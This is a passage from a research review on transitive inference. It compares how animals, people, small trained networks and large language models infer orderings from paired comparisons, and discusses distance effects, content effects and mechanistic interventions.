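The theory also suggests why Stromer's participants and the monkeys chose between unconnected lists as they did. Keeping scores small centres each list on zero, so with *α* at 0 a system that learned two five-item lists, A to E and F to J, would give both lists the scores 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. It would therefore choose the second item of either list over the fourth item of the other. Linking the lists is harder, because training only on the linking pair, E over F, would not change the scores of D and G, and the system would still choose G. It would have to train on the older pairs again to put D above G, whereas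 betasort can move items that were absent from the trial after a single mistake.

Small weights don't always lead to an ordered list. Lippl and colleagues found that networks that substantially change their internal units during training generalised poorly on this task, although such changes help on many others. These networks also keep weights small, but in their hidden layers, which produces a local code that isn't transitive.

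### Lists with an exception

Sometimes one premise doesn't fit an ordered list. Cheng and Lippl studied a list of nine items in which each beats the next, but the sixth also beats the fourth. The fourth, fifth and sixth items therefore form a circle, with three items ranked in order above it and three below. Scores can't represent a circle, so the system has to memorise it with pair codes.

If *α* is 0, the system gives the three items in the circle equal scores and orders the rest of the list correctly. With a higher *α* it can memorise the circle, but this distorts the scores of the other items. Keeping scores small pulls the top three items down towards zero and the bottom three up. With a high enough *α*, the third item falls below the seventh and the system consistently gets that pair wrong, which never happens with an ordinary list.

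Cheng and Lippl then trained four small language models, with one to four billion parameters, on questions about which of two sports teams would win. Many of the teams were fictional, so the models couldn't know the answers beforehand. After training on neighbouring pairs from an ordinary nine-team list, the models generally answered interior pairs above chance, and did better on distant pairs and pairs near the ends. When the list contained an exception, they still did well on pairs within each outer section but were unreliable on pairs that spanned sections, sometimes scoring below 50%. When only the final layer was trained, a stronger penalty on changing the weights pushed accuracy on the third team against the seventh below chance, as the theory predicted.

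The errors are stronger evidence for the theory than the successes, because many theories predict that a model will choose B over D, but few predict that it will consistently reverse one particular pair after learning an exception elsewhere in the list. However, the theory doesn't account for the effect of prior knowledge. Most of the models did better when the premises matched the true ranking of poker hands than when the premises reversed it.

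### Networks that hold one item in memory

The networks described so far receive both items at once. Kay, Biderman and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task*, used recurrent networks, which can carry information over time because their activity feeds back into them. The network received one item, then no input for a short delay, then the other item, and had to choose between them.

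The list had seven items, and training used only neighbouring pairs. Kay and colleagues trained 200 networks of each type, with different limits on their weights and activity and different initial strengths of connection. Every network learned the premise pairs, but some still made mistakes on the test pairs. These are the numbers that did, out of 200 of each type:

| Constraints on the network | All connections trained | Only recurrent connections trained |
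|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0 | 19 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 35 |
| Low | 8 | 90 |
| Lowest | 38 | 135 |

Of the 2,000 networks, 1,673 generalised fully. The other 327 had learned the premises perfectly but made mistakes on new pairs, so learning the premises perfectly does not guarantee an ordered list. Tighter constraints clearly helped. By comparison, all 200 networks without recurrent connections generalised when they received both items at once.

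The recurrent networks that generalised all showed the distance effect and did better with end items, although their training rewarded neither pattern. Kay and colleagues found that the more constrained networks used a fairly simple method. The first item moves the network's activity to a point on a line according to the item's rank. During the delay, the activity rotates through half a circle, which reverses its sign. The second item then adds its own rank, and the sign of the result gives the answer. If the first item is at 3 and the second at 1, the result is −3 + 1 = −2.

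This is an ordered representation in the full sense, with positions on a scale and an operation that compares them. People may not do the task this way. In a large experiment with the same delay, their behaviour was inconsistent with a class of networks that typically used an intuitive solution of this kind.

### One order in the weights, or a new order in every prompt

Language models are transformers, networks that use attention to let each position in a text draw on information from earlier positions. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small two-layer transformers on lists of seven images of handwritten characters. They compared learning an order in the weights with reading it from the input.

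For in-weights learning, the seven images kept the same order throughout training. The network saw some unrelated pairs with random labels, followed by two neighbouring items from the list, and had to report which ranked higher. The unrelated pairs gave no information about the order, so the network had to store it in its weights. After training, its accuracy was above chance at every distance, and higher for distant pairs and pairs with an end item. The main pattern in its final layer arranged the pairs by how far apart the items were and which came first.

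For in-context learning, every example had a new random order. The input listed all six neighbouring pairs in both directions with the correct labels, and the question in training was always about one of those pairs. The network learned to answer these questions almost perfectly, after a sudden improvement around 12,000 training steps. On non-neighbouring pairs, it was at chance when both items were interior. It did better than chance when the pair included an end item, which it could answer from the fact that the top item, A, only appears as the higher item.

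Geerts and colleagues traced the failure to a match-and-copy mechanism in the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier positions to use. Some heads in the first layer linked each label to the pair before it. Some heads in the second layer found the pair that matched the question and copied that pair's label. These second-layer heads became much better at finding the match just as accuracy jumped.

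To check that this mechanism produced the answers, the researchers switched heads off. Removing a single second-layer head usually did little damage, although one head that was poor at matching was essential. When they kept only that head and one other, accuracy depended on how strongly the other head attended to the matching pair. These tests are better evidence than the attention patterns alone, because a head can attend to the right place without affecting the answer.

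Copying is a shortcut, but it solved the training task. The input contained the answer to every question, so working out the order offered no advantage. Geerts and colleagues then changed the training in two ways, each of which produced transitive choices.

The first change was to include questions about non-neighbouring pairs. The network learned to answer interior pairs correctly, even though each example had a new order. However, it showed no distance effect, so a network can combine premises correctly without showing the pattern psychologists usually look for.

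The second change was to train a network on linear regression instead of the ranking task. Each input contained 12 examples of numbers and results that followed the same linear rule, with some noise, and the network had to predict another result. The rule was different every time, so the network had to work it out from the examples. Geerts and colleagues then tested the network on the ranking task without further training. It chose correctly on interior pairs and showed both the distance effect and the advantage for end items. Its attention was spread widely, with no sign of the matching and copying mechanism.

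Regression probably helps because it has the same additive form as Lippl's simplest system. A linear rule for a pair of items adds a separate contribution from each item, and that contribution acts as the item's score. The network had learned to fit such rules to its input, so it could fit scores to the premises as it processed them. The main results held in ten runs with different random starting points. The network that copied still failed when the other standard transformer layers were added.

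### Number lines and circles

Geerts and colleagues also tested large language models from the Gemini 2.5, Gemma 3 and GPT-5 families. Each problem gave comparisons between 20 items and then asked about two of the items. Some lists followed the order of the items' real sizes, some reversed it, and others shuffled the items or used meaningless strings. The models had to answer yes or no at once, with their reasoning turned off or set to the minimum.

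One prompt told the model to imagine the items on a number line from smallest to largest, and another to imagine them on a circle. The number line led to higher accuracy than the circle in every model except the smallest, Gemma 1B. The difference was largest when the lists were reversed or shuffled, which kept models from relying on prior knowledge of real sizes. On the reversed lists, the difference grew with model size among the Gemma models.

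The result fits the idea that an ordered representation helps when the premises are in the prompt. However, a circle that runs from smallest to largest is a strange instruction and may have confused the models. If so, much of the difference could come from the circle prompt hurting performance rather than the line prompt improving it. The experiment also didn't measure the large models' internal representations of the items, so it can't show that either prompt changed them.

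### Many separate chains

A different kind of shortcut appears when there are many lists to learn. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained one-layer transformers on sets of separate chains. Given two items, the network had to decide whether the second could be reached from the first. The networks trained only on pairs up to a certain distance apart and were tested on pairs further apart.

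As the number of chains grew, networks that answered immediately did worse on the longer distances, while networks trained to list the items in the second item's chain before answering stayed accurate. Tong and colleagues attribute the difference to chain-specific correlations that the networks answering immediately learned from nearby pairs, and that could fail at greater distances. After listing the chain, a network only has to check whether the first item appears in it, which works the same way at any distance.

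For long chains, though, answering directly worked better. When the chains doubled in length, networks that answered directly had to be about twice as wide to stay accurate, while networks that listed the items had to be about four times as wide. The relevant item was harder to pick out from a longer list. Tong and colleagues found a similar trade-off in larger models trained on millions of logic problems, where a main failure was not finishing long proofs.

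The chain task is a poor test of order, though. Most of the wrong pairs combined items from different chains, so a network could succeed by recognising which items belong together, without representing which comes first. A test with more reversed pairs would be harder to pass this way.

### Learned order and inferred order

Lippl's systems, most of Kay's recurrent networks and Geerts's in-weights transformer all learned an ordered list by correcting errors on neighbouring pairs. Ordinary error-driven learning can therefore produce an ordered representation in practice as well as in principle, so we can't distinguish the associative account from the representational one by saying that the first describes learning and the second describes reasoning.

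Geerts's transformers all learned by gradient descent, but one stored an order in its weights, another copied matching premises, and a third, trained on regression, fitted scores to premises it had never seen before. The first had combined the premises by the end of training, so at the test it only had to compare two items. The third received a new list with each question and had to combine the premises then.

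Even a network that has learned a good scale may rank two items whose order the premises don't determine. Suppose the premises are that A beats B, B beats C, D beats C and D beats E. They imply nothing about the order of B and D. A system that codes items separately gives B and D equal scores, because each is one place above C. A tally of rewards favours D, which always wins. In Lippl's theory, a system with *α* at 0.2 also favours D, by 0.36. On the ordinary five-item list, the same system would choose B over D and appear to have inferred the order.

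## Animal-style tests given to language models

A language model's choice of B over D therefore needs the same controls as a pigeon's. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, applied several of these controls to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. They recommend five principles from research on animals:

1. Design control conditions as a critic would, looking for other explanations of a success.
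2. Vary the materials, to check that the subject isn't relying on something peculiar to one set of them.
3. Study the kinds of mistakes a subject makes, as well as whether it passes.
4. Keep claims about behaviour separate from claims about the mechanism behind it.
5. Adapt the task to the subject, so that it doesn't fail for irrelevant reasons.

The preprint of *Position* describes two animal experiments that show why these principles matter. In one, chimpanzees saw a picture and then had to pick the same picture from several options. They were right more than 90% of the time, but further controls showed that they had memorised 17 separate rules about what to choose. In the other, pigeons memorised answers when a similar task used 24 pictures and switched to a general rule when it used many more, up to 768. The pigeon result also suggests that failing one version of a task does not rule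 out an ability, since an animal that relies on memory in one version may still be able to use a rule in another.

### An order stated in the prompt

In the first experiment, the prompt listed six comparisons that put seven items in order, and GPT-4o had to say which of two items was bigger. The researchers asked about all 21 pairs. Some lists ranked animals by their real size, some ranked them in reverse, and some used random eight-character strings. Each kind of list came in two versions, one with "bigger than" and one with ">".

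The table compares the accuracy figures in the preprint of *Position* with what two shortcuts would score if all 21 pairs counted equally.

| List | GPT-4o | Using only real sizes | Copying, tallying and guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in true order | 97% | 100% | 86% |
| Random strings | 92% | 50% | 86% |
| Animals in reversed order | 78% | 0% | 86% |

A model that ignored the premises and used only its knowledge of real animals would get every pair in the reversed lists wrong. GPT-4o got most of them right, so it was using the premises in some way.

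The other shortcut uses the premises without combining them. It copies the answers for the six stated pairs. For the nine test pairs with an end item, it relies on the top item appearing only as the bigger one and the bottom item only as the smaller one. It guesses on the six interior test pairs. This shortcut would score above GPT-4o's 78% on the reversed lists, so that figure is no evidence that GPT-4o combined premises. GPT-4o's 92% average on the random strings is better evidence, because the model must have got at least 70% of the interior test pairs right to reach it, with no real sizes to help.

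The order of the premises may be another cue. If they run from the top of the list to the bottom, a model can pick whichever item the prompt mentions first. *ReCogLab* (Liu, Prior and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on similar comparison problems and found that nearly all of them did worse when the premises came in random order. The drop could come from losing this cue or from the extra difficulty of finding the next premise in a jumbled list. Models also did better with premises in reverse order than in random order, which fits both explanations.

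GPT-4o showed a distance effect with all three kinds of list and both wordings. Wu and Deng also reported this effect in language models in 2025, according to *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026). But in Rane's test, distant pairs are more likely to include an end item, a confound that Vasconcelos warned about in animal tests. Two of the five pairs two places apart include an end item, compared with two of the three pairs four places apart and all pairs further apart. GPT-4o could therefore have done better on distant pairs without having an internal scale.

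### An order taught by feedback

The second experiment was much closer to the pigeon experiments. The researchers listed seven words with no natural order in a random sequence. GPT-4o saw two neighbouring words at a time, chose one, and learned in the next message whether its choice was correct. After 60 of these trials, ten for each neighbouring pair, it was tested on pairs it had never seen together. The researchers ran the procedure ten times.

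GPT-4o learned each premise pair within three to five trials. On the new pairs it was right 40% of the time, which the researchers treat as chance, and its accuracy did not vary with distance.

The preprint of *Position* is inconsistent about which new pairs the model was tested on. The method excludes the end items, but the results cover distances from two to six, and in a list of seven any pair more than four places apart includes an end item. If the test included such pairs, the score is more surprising, because GPT-4o could have solved them with a simple tally of "correct" and "incorrect". It would then have failed to use even the shortcut that pigeons and rats use on a three-item list.

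Rane and colleagues conclude that the experiments demonstrate "the lack of a generalizable TI [transitive inference] ability in GPT-4o". They reason that a model with a general ability should do about equally well whether it reads the order in a sentence or learns it from feedback.

### What the feedback leaves open

This conclusion seems too strong, because the second experiment removed information as well as words. Unlike "bigger than", "correct" doesn't indicate that the relation is transitive, just as food doesn't indicate to a pigeon that the items form a series.

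The feedback does not cover 15 of the 21 pairs that seven words can form. Each of those 15 could go either way, so 32,768 complete sets of answers are consistent with everything GPT-4o learned, and only one of these sets is a ranking. A careful reasoner could learn all six premise pairs perfectly and still decline to say anything about B and D.

The best reply available to Rane and colleagues is that GPT-4o should have guessed that there was a ranking. If the experimenter had tossed a coin to choose the correct word in each of the six pairs, only 2 of the 64 possible results would have arranged all seven words in a single chain, as the actual feedback did. That feedback is therefore 32 times as likely if the experimenter was teaching neighbouring pairs from a ranking as if the answers were arbitrary. A reasoner who started at odds of ten to one against a ranking should have ended at about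 three to one in favour.

GPT-4o also had to pick one of two words, so even a weak tendency to treat the words as ranked should have raised its score above 50%. Monkeys and pigeons pass similar tests, and they aren't told about a ranking either.

The calculation depends on the alternative being coin tosses. A circular list with one pair left out would produce the same feedback as a ranking, so the feedback isn't evidence for one over the other. But rankings are far more common than circular lists, and GPT-4o showed a real weakness in not acting on the more likely possibility.

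But this weakness differs from the one Rane and colleagues describe. Guessing that an experimenter has a ranking in mind is induction, while working out how B compares with D from a known ranking is deduction. GPT-4o's results with random strings suggest that it may have been poor at the induction and reasonably good at the deduction. Kumaran and Ludwig's experiment with galaxies showed that a hint about the ranking helps people too.

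The comparison with pigeons also reflects less badly on GPT-4o than it seems to. A pigeon can choose B over D because its mistakes over thousands of trials have pushed D's value below B's. GPT-4o's weights didn't change during the experiment, and it made few mistakes before it had learned the pairs. Its failure might show only that it lacked a shortcut that pigeons have. Or it might have been copying answers from earlier in the conversation, like one of the transformers that Geerts and colleagues trained, and so had nothing to copy for a new pair.

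The result is also hard to generalise because it comes from one model, ten runs and one introductory prompt. In each trial GPT-4o had to choose between two words, and unlike many later models, it was not trained to reason at length before answering. If it could have written down the six pairs and looked for a pattern, it might well have noticed the chain.

An experimenter could easily separate these explanations by repeating the same 60 trials with one sentence added before the test, saying that the words have a fixed ranking. If accuracy rose sharply, the model had been able to combine the premises but hadn't assumed an order. If accuracy stayed at chance even when the model could write out its reasoning, the case that the model lacks the ability would be much stronger.

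GPT-4o's scores are now mainly of historical interest. In November 2026, Russin and colleagues reported testing up to 19 language models on transitive inference, using premises stated in the prompt or facts the models already knew. These tests usefully update Rane's first experiment, but they don't show whether newer models would pass the second.

### Feedback about a known relation

Han and McClelland's experiment in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* comes closer to the missing control. They also taught a list through feedback, but they named the relation. People and models learned how five famous Americans ranked at chess by judging whether statements such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein" were true or false. Nobody knows how these Americans would really have ranked, so the order had to come from the training.

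Of the 72 people who took part, 54 learned the statements well enough to be included in the analysis. The researchers also trained three open models, each with about 70 billion parameters, on the same statements until the models got every one right. The final test covered all ten pairs, including the premise pairs, with each pair worded in four ways.

| | Einstein ranked above Presley | Presley ranked above Einstein |
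|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 86% |
| Models trained on the statements | 79% | 73% |

"Better at chess" implies a ranking, so the models can't have done worse simply because they didn't know that the relation was transitive. They may instead have failed because they couldn't reverse the training statements, which always named the two people in a pair in the same order. When the researchers swapped the names, the models fell to chance, even though they only needed to know that if Lincoln is better than Einstein, Einstein is worse than Lincoln. Every test of transitive inference required at least one such reversal, so a model that couldn't reverse a statement lacked a premise it needed. Its mistakes on the test pairs are therefore weak evidence of whether it could have combined the premises.

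The researchers also put the training statements and their answers in the prompt, without changing the models' weights. The models did better this way but still worse than people, even when the models could reason before answering. Their accuracy on many test pairs also depended on whether Einstein ranked above Presley.

This dependence is especially awkward because Einstein and Presley were always second and fourth in the list, which makes them the only interior pair. When Einstein ranks higher, a model could answer correctly by assuming that a physicist plays better chess than a singer. The lists that put Presley higher are a fairer test because this assumption contradicts their premises.

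One of the models, Llama 3.1 70B, was almost perfect when the prompt contained the complete ranking on one line. So it could compare two positions in a ranking but had trouble building the ranking from separate statements. Many of the people seem to have built a ranking without being told to. By the time of the test, 37 of the 54 reported having one in mind, and as a group they did better than the others.

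### Premises that contradict what the model knows

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of prior knowledge more systematically. They listed 540 objects, had Google's Gemini Pro estimate their sizes and weights, and generated comparison problems in three versions. The premises agree with the real world in the congruent version (whales are larger than minnows) and contradict it in the incongruent version (minnows are larger than whales). The third version replaces the objects' names with random five-character strings, about which the model should have no beliefs.

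The models were most accurate on the congruent problems, less accurate on the random strings and least accurate on the incongruent problems, where some were right less than half the time. A model that lost track of the premises and guessed would have been right about half the time, so these models were probably often giving the real-world answer.

The random strings separate two causes of a low score on incongruent problems. Accuracy on the strings measures how well a model can use premises when it has nothing else to go on, and the further drop on incongruent problems measures how much its knowledge interferes. In Rane's first experiment, GPT-4o scored 92% on strings and 14 percentage points lower on reversed animals, so most of its errors on the reversed lists seem to have come from interference.

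A fully reversed list is an imperfect control because a model could recall the real order and flip every answer. Shuffling the list prevents this because the real order then agrees with the premises on about half of the pairs, so neither the real answers nor the flipped ones should do better than chance on average. Geerts's and Russin's groups both used shuffled and reversed lists.

People also do worse on incongruent problems, so this content effect in a model doesn't by itself show that the model isn't reasoning. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave three kinds of logic problem with new wording to people and several language models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2.

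In the simplest problems, people and models had to infer what follows from a single comparison. For example, if puddles are bigger than seas, then seas are smaller than puddles. Both groups were very accurate, and content had no statistically significant effect on either group's accuracy, although it had some effect on the models' confidence in their answers.

The second kind of problem was to judge whether a short argument was logically valid. This was harder, and on these problems people and every model were significantly more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one. They tended to accept arguments with believable conclusions, whether or not the conclusions followed. In a 1983 experiment that Lampinen and colleagues cite, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

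The third was the Wason selection task, in which the subject must decide which cards to turn over to check a rule. An abstract rule might be that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. A realistic one might be that anyone drinking alcohol is at least 21. People did better with realistic rules, as did three of the five models. The advantage for the other two was only marginally significant. Large models generally did better than people, although they tended to show larger content effects, so a larger content effect doesn't necessarily mean worse reasoning.

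A content effect shows that the premises weren't the only thing that determined the answer, but it doesn't prove that the subject wasn't inferring. People showed the effect too, and their judgments of the arguments still depended on whether the arguments were valid, as did most of the models'. A subject might work through the premises correctly most of the time and fall back on belief when the problem gets hard, which would explain why the effect was so small for single comparisons. Or it might draw the right conclusion and then reject it as absurd.

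Liu and colleagues warn that two entirely different mechanisms could produce the same effect, so the similarity to people isn't evidence that the models do infer, either. A model that couldn't combine premises would show a large content effect because it would have only its beliefs to go on. Its performance on shuffled lists and random strings, where beliefs can't supply the answers, distinguishes it from a person who is sometimes swayed by belief.

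### Questions that the premises don't answer

Most of these tests include only questions with a definite answer, so they can't show whether a model recognizes when the premises don't determine the answer. Liu and colleagues tested this by arranging the premises as a branching tree instead of a single chain. For example, if a piano is heavier than both a chair and a lamp, nothing follows about which of those two is heavier. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "unknown", and the instructions told them that some questions might have no definite answer.

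Newer models tended to recognise these cases better, but many models still answered "yes" too often. People have a similar bias towards agreeing. In an ordinary test of transitive inference, this bias could be mistaken for reasoning whenever the correct answer was "yes". Asking each question in both directions would reveal the bias.

The same researchers also gave models sets of premises that sometimes formed a circle, and asked whether the premises were consistent. Larger models did better. The test is demanding because the question names no items, so the model can't simply search for a relevant premise, and prior knowledge of two particular items helps little. But it measures something slightly different from transitive inference, since a model might recognise that one set of premises is inconsistent and still fail to rank two items from a consistent set.

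Rane's feedback experiment offered only two words to choose from, so a model that did not assume the words were ranked would score about 50%, the same as a model that could not make the inference. An "unknown" option would have made the results much easier to interpret. If GPT-4o had answered "unknown" for B against D, and then chosen B once it was told that the words were ranked, its first answer would have been a sign of good reasoning.

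## Reading from memory or deriving step by step: opposite effects of distance

An "unknown" option can show whether a model identifies when the premises settle a question, but not how it gets the answer when they do. To study how, Russin and colleagues looked at the effect of distance between items in a list. In what they call the geometric strategy, a reasoner compares positions in an ordered representation, which should produce the ordinary distance effect. In the algebraic strategy, it links premises step by step, which should reverse the effect. They expected both people and language models to show the ordinary effect for lists they had learned well and the reversed effect for lists they had only just seen.

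### Why the predictions differ

Suppose a subject reads each item's position off an internal scale with a random error, and the standard deviation of the error is one place. The error in the difference between two positions then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 places. The subject picks the wrong item only if this error outweighs the true distance *d*, so

accuracy = Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a normally distributed error is less than *x* standard deviations above its mean.

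Now suppose the subject links premises instead, and each step succeeds 90% of the time. Items *d* places apart need *d* steps, and the subject guesses if any of them fails, so

accuracy = 0.9^*d* + ½(1 − 0.9^*d*)

| Places apart | Comparing noisy positions | Linking fallible steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 95% |
| 2 | 92% | 91% |
| 3 | 98% | 86% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 83% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 77% |

The two processes are about equally accurate at distance two. With these error rates, B against D couldn't distinguish them at all.

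Russin and colleagues make slightly different assumptions. Their remembered positions are noisier. The difference between two positions has a standard deviation of three places, so accuracy is only 75% at distance two and 91% at distance four. In their version of derivation, steps never fail, but the subject has a limit of one to five steps, chosen at random. It starts at one of the two items and moves along the list in a random direction until it reaches the other item or the end of the list. Reaching the end also settles the question, because the other item must be in the other direction. If the subject runs out of steps first, it guesses.

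On a nine-item list whose end items never appear in questions, these assumptions give an accuracy of 85% at distance two and 75% at distance six. Accuracy falls slowly because a walk in the wrong direction tends to be short when the two items are far apart. Premise pairs, which are at distance one, need no walk, so their accuracy is 100%, and the biggest drop is between distances one and two.

### Networks trained to derive

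Russin and colleagues first tested the predictions on ten small transformers that they had taught to derive answers. They had trained the networks on many lists, with the premises in the input and worked chains leading from one item to the other. They then trained each network on neighbouring pairs from a single seven-item list, this time with answers only.

Accuracy rose with distance when the networks answered immediately about the list they had learned, but fell with distance when they wrote out steps for new lists. More distant pairs needed more steps, and the fall in accuracy depended partly on the scoring, which averaged over limits of one to five steps and so cut off many of the longer derivations.

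This shows that stepwise derivation can reverse the distance effect, but it doesn't have to. The researchers also trained networks on three other ways of writing out the steps. In one, the network wrote its running conclusion at each step (B over C, then B over D, then B over E) instead of copying the next premise. These networks needed slightly fewer steps for distant pairs than near ones, perhaps because they had learned a shortcut to the distant relations.

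### People with learned and new lists

In the first human experiment, 40 people played a game about which objects aliens prefer. They learned one order of seven pictures from 100 questions about neighbouring pictures, with feedback on every answer. Each screen also showed clues, pairs of pictures with the preferred one on top. On a tenth of the trials, grey boxes covered the clues, so people had to answer from memory.

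In the test, people answered questions about the learned pictures with the clues covered, and about new pictures with all the clues visible. As distance increased, accuracy rose on the learned list and fell on the new lists. On the new lists, people took about 5 seconds to compare neighbouring pictures and about 15 seconds for the most distant pair. On the learned list, they took between 1.7 and 3.3 seconds, and distance had no reliable effect on their speed.

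The response times are more convincing than the accuracy results. On the new lists, 39 of the 40 people slowed down as distance increased, but only 22 showed both expected effects on accuracy. End items may also explain some of the rise in accuracy on the learned list, since people did well on every pair that contained the bottom picture.

People seem to have switched methods during training. In the first half, they made more mistakes when the clues required more links. In the second half, the number of links hardly affected their accuracy, but it still slowed them down a little.

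The second experiment used animals whose relative weights people already knew. Each of 48 questions listed eight statements, in scrambled order, about which animal was heavier, and asked people to compare two animals according to the statements. For 49 people the statements matched the animals' real weights, and for another 50 the statements followed a shuffled weight order. Accuracy rose with distance in the first group and fell in the second. The median response time was 1.9 seconds in the first group, hardly long enough to read eight statements, and 10.3 seconds in the second.

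In the shuffled group, the real weights agreed with the statements on half of the questions:

| Shuffled statements | Neighbouring animals | Two to six places apart |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with real weights on the question | 95% | 83% to 87% |
| Contradicted real weights on the question | 76% | 56% to 61% |

Accuracy falls almost entirely between distance one, where a single statement contains the answer, and distance two, and is nearly flat after that. People could produce much the same pattern without deriving anything if they looked for a statement naming both animals and, when there wasn't one, guessed or used the animals' real weights.

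Response times again suggest that at least some people were deriving their answers. The typical person in the shuffled group took about 10% longer for each extra place. Those who reported rarely or never using their knowledge of real animals slowed down the most, by about 15% per place.

The shuffled condition was also much harder to get through. Twelve people quit and the researchers excluded 17 for answering at chance, while in the other group two quit and one was excluded. The main effects remained when the researchers included the people who had answered at chance.

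### Language models with stored and new orders

Russin and colleagues gave similar tests to 22 open language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They tested in-weights knowledge by asking about five real orders, such as countries by population, without giving any premises. They tested in-context information by giving ten scrambled premises that ranked 11 people by height or 11 invented cities by population. They asked only about the middle seven items, because some models did better on items near the ends. Each pair appeared once in a true statement and once in a false one, so a model that always answered "true" would score 50%.

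Four models were at chance on the real orders. As distance increased, 15 of the other 18 became more accurate on the real orders and less accurate on the new premises. The models gave these answers without first writing any reasoning.

The researchers then let the models write a chain of thought and cut it off at various lengths, up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each model, they recorded the shortest length at which it reached 90% of its best accuracy. In 18 of the 19 models that did well enough for this comparison, new premises required a longer chain of thought than real orders, and the length required for new premises grew with distance.

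### Other ways to get a reversed effect

The result for 15 of 18 models is weaker evidence of derivation than it seems, because a model could have counted as showing a reversed distance effect without ever combining two premises. Suppose a model copies the answer when a premise contains it and guesses otherwise, like one of the transformers that Geerts and colleagues trained. If no questions involved end items, it would score 100% at distance one and 50% at every other distance. A straight line fitted to its scores at distances one to six would fall by about seven percentage points per place, and Russin and colleagues used this kind of line to measure each model's distance effect.

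A failed search for premises could produce a more gradual decline. Suppose a model looks only at the premises that mention the two items in the question. For B and D, it finds that B beats C and C beats D, so it can infer that B beats D. For B and E, the premises it finds have no item in common, so it has to guess. If it also sometimes misses a premise, its accuracy will fall from distance one to two and again from two to three. Such a model can make only the shortest possible inference, but its reversed effect might suggest that it can follow a chain of any length.

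People can show a reversed effect without deriving anything. Adults who judge whether numbers are in order are often faster with consecutive numbers, such as 3, 4, 5, than with widely spaced ones. *The presence of the reverse distance effect* found this pattern only when the consecutive sequences were also considerably more familiar than the others. *Concepts of order* discusses a related explanation, that people first check whether the numbers match the counting sequence and check further only if there is no match. Premise pairs could have a similar advantage for a language model because they appear in the prompt.

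Researchers can test these alternatives by leaving out the premise pairs and looking for a steady decline from distance two to distance six. Varying the reasoning budget also helps, since a model that only copies gains nothing from a longer chain of thought. Russin and colleagues also counted how many of the necessary links Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-32B had written down, where a question at distance *d* requires *d* − 1 links, each combining premises. With new premises, both models had written at least 90% of the links by 512 tokens, at every distance. This is much better evidence of stepwise derivation than the immediate answers.

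A missing reversed effect is also hard to interpret. If each step succeeded 99.9% of the time, accuracy would fall only from 99.95% at distance one to 99.7% at distance six, a drop most experiments couldn't detect. Strong models that write long chains of thought may well be this reliable on short lists. Response times, reasoning budgets or confidence could still reveal an effect when accuracy can't. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026), Singh found the ordinary effect in confidence. Small transformers became more confident as distance increased, even when their accuracy was at its ceiling.

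Subjects may also combine new premises once instead of linking them again for each question. Someone who hears that Adele is taller than Billie and that Taylor is taller than Adele might first put all three in order, as *Inferior parietal cortex represents relational structures for explicit transitive inference* suggests, and then read the answer from that order. This would be inference, but it could produce an ordinary distance effect.

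Russin and colleagues expect subjects to avoid this method because it requires reading every premise, while a derivation needs only some of them. That argument works better for people than for language models, which process the whole prompt before they answer. The researchers admit that this makes the reversed effect in language models surprising. They suggest that a model may have too few layers to sort a long list before it starts writing, or that this skill may be hard to learn.

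*Position* reported an ordinary distance effect for GPT-4o with the premises in its prompt. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the newer results, because questions about end items could have produced the effect. GPT-4o might also have put the items in order as it read the premises. Testing one model on the same lists with and without questions about end items would help distinguish these explanations.

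### When the premises contradict stored knowledge

A model that can use either process may get two different answers when the premises contradict what it knows. Russin and colleagues tested the 22 models on premises that matched the five real orders, reversed them, or shuffled them, and told the models to rely only on the premises. In 81 of the 110 combinations of model and order, immediate answers were more accurate with matching premises than with reversed ones. The models also did worse on reversed premises when they knew the real order better.

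Accuracy on reversed premises rose with the budget for written reasoning in 98 of the 110 combinations. Where the researchers could estimate the reasoning needed at both distances, distance six needed more than distance one in 57 of 66 cases with reversed premises and 60 of 66 with shuffled ones, but in only 52 of 89 with matching premises. This is roughly what one would expect if the models often answered from stored knowledge when it agreed with the premises and worked through the premises when it didn't.

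Some of the chains went wrong. In one, Qwen2.5-32B was working with reversed state populations but connected two correct chains with the claim that Texas has more people than Kansas, which is true in the real world but contradicts the premises. Stored knowledge had interfered with the derivation itself. In another, Qwen3-32B derived the right conclusion but gave the wrong answer when the researchers asked for it.

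### Disabling each process separately

The behavioural results would fit two separate mechanisms, but they would also fit a single mechanism for which some questions are harder. Russin and colleagues therefore intervened inside Qwen3-32B. They first looked for a rank direction, a pattern in the model's internal activity that varies with an item's place in a real order, such as states by population. They erased this pattern wherever the prompt or the chain of thought mentioned an item. Separately, they disabled the 32 attention heads, out of 4,096, that attended most to the relevant premises while the model was combining them. They did this by replacing each head's output with its average output.

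| Intervention | Immediate answers about real orders | Answers after reasoning from premises |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing the rank direction | Less accurate | About as accurate as before |
| Disabling the premise-reading heads | About as accurate as before | Less accurate |

Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. It held for states, countries and cities. Erasing a random direction or disabling 32 random heads had little effect. The scores covered only distances two to six, so copying a single premise can't explain the accuracy after reasoning. These results are good evidence that the two kinds of answer depend on partly separate mechanisms.

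The evidence that Qwen3-32B compares positions on a scale is weaker. If it did, reversing the rank direction should have made it tend to choose the smaller state. In the small transformers, this reversal pushed accuracy below chance and reversed the distance effect. In Qwen3-32B it did neither, and replacing the real order with an unrelated one changed the model's answers only slightly. The model evidently needs something in the rank direction to answer well, but it might combine this with other information about each state.

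### The comparison with midazolam

Russin and colleagues also asked whether the two processes compete during learning. They started from Frank, O'Reilly and Curran's experiment with the sedative midazolam, *When memory fails, intuition reigns* (2006). People who took the drug before training did better on new pairs despite poorer recall. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.03), but each condition had only 11 people.

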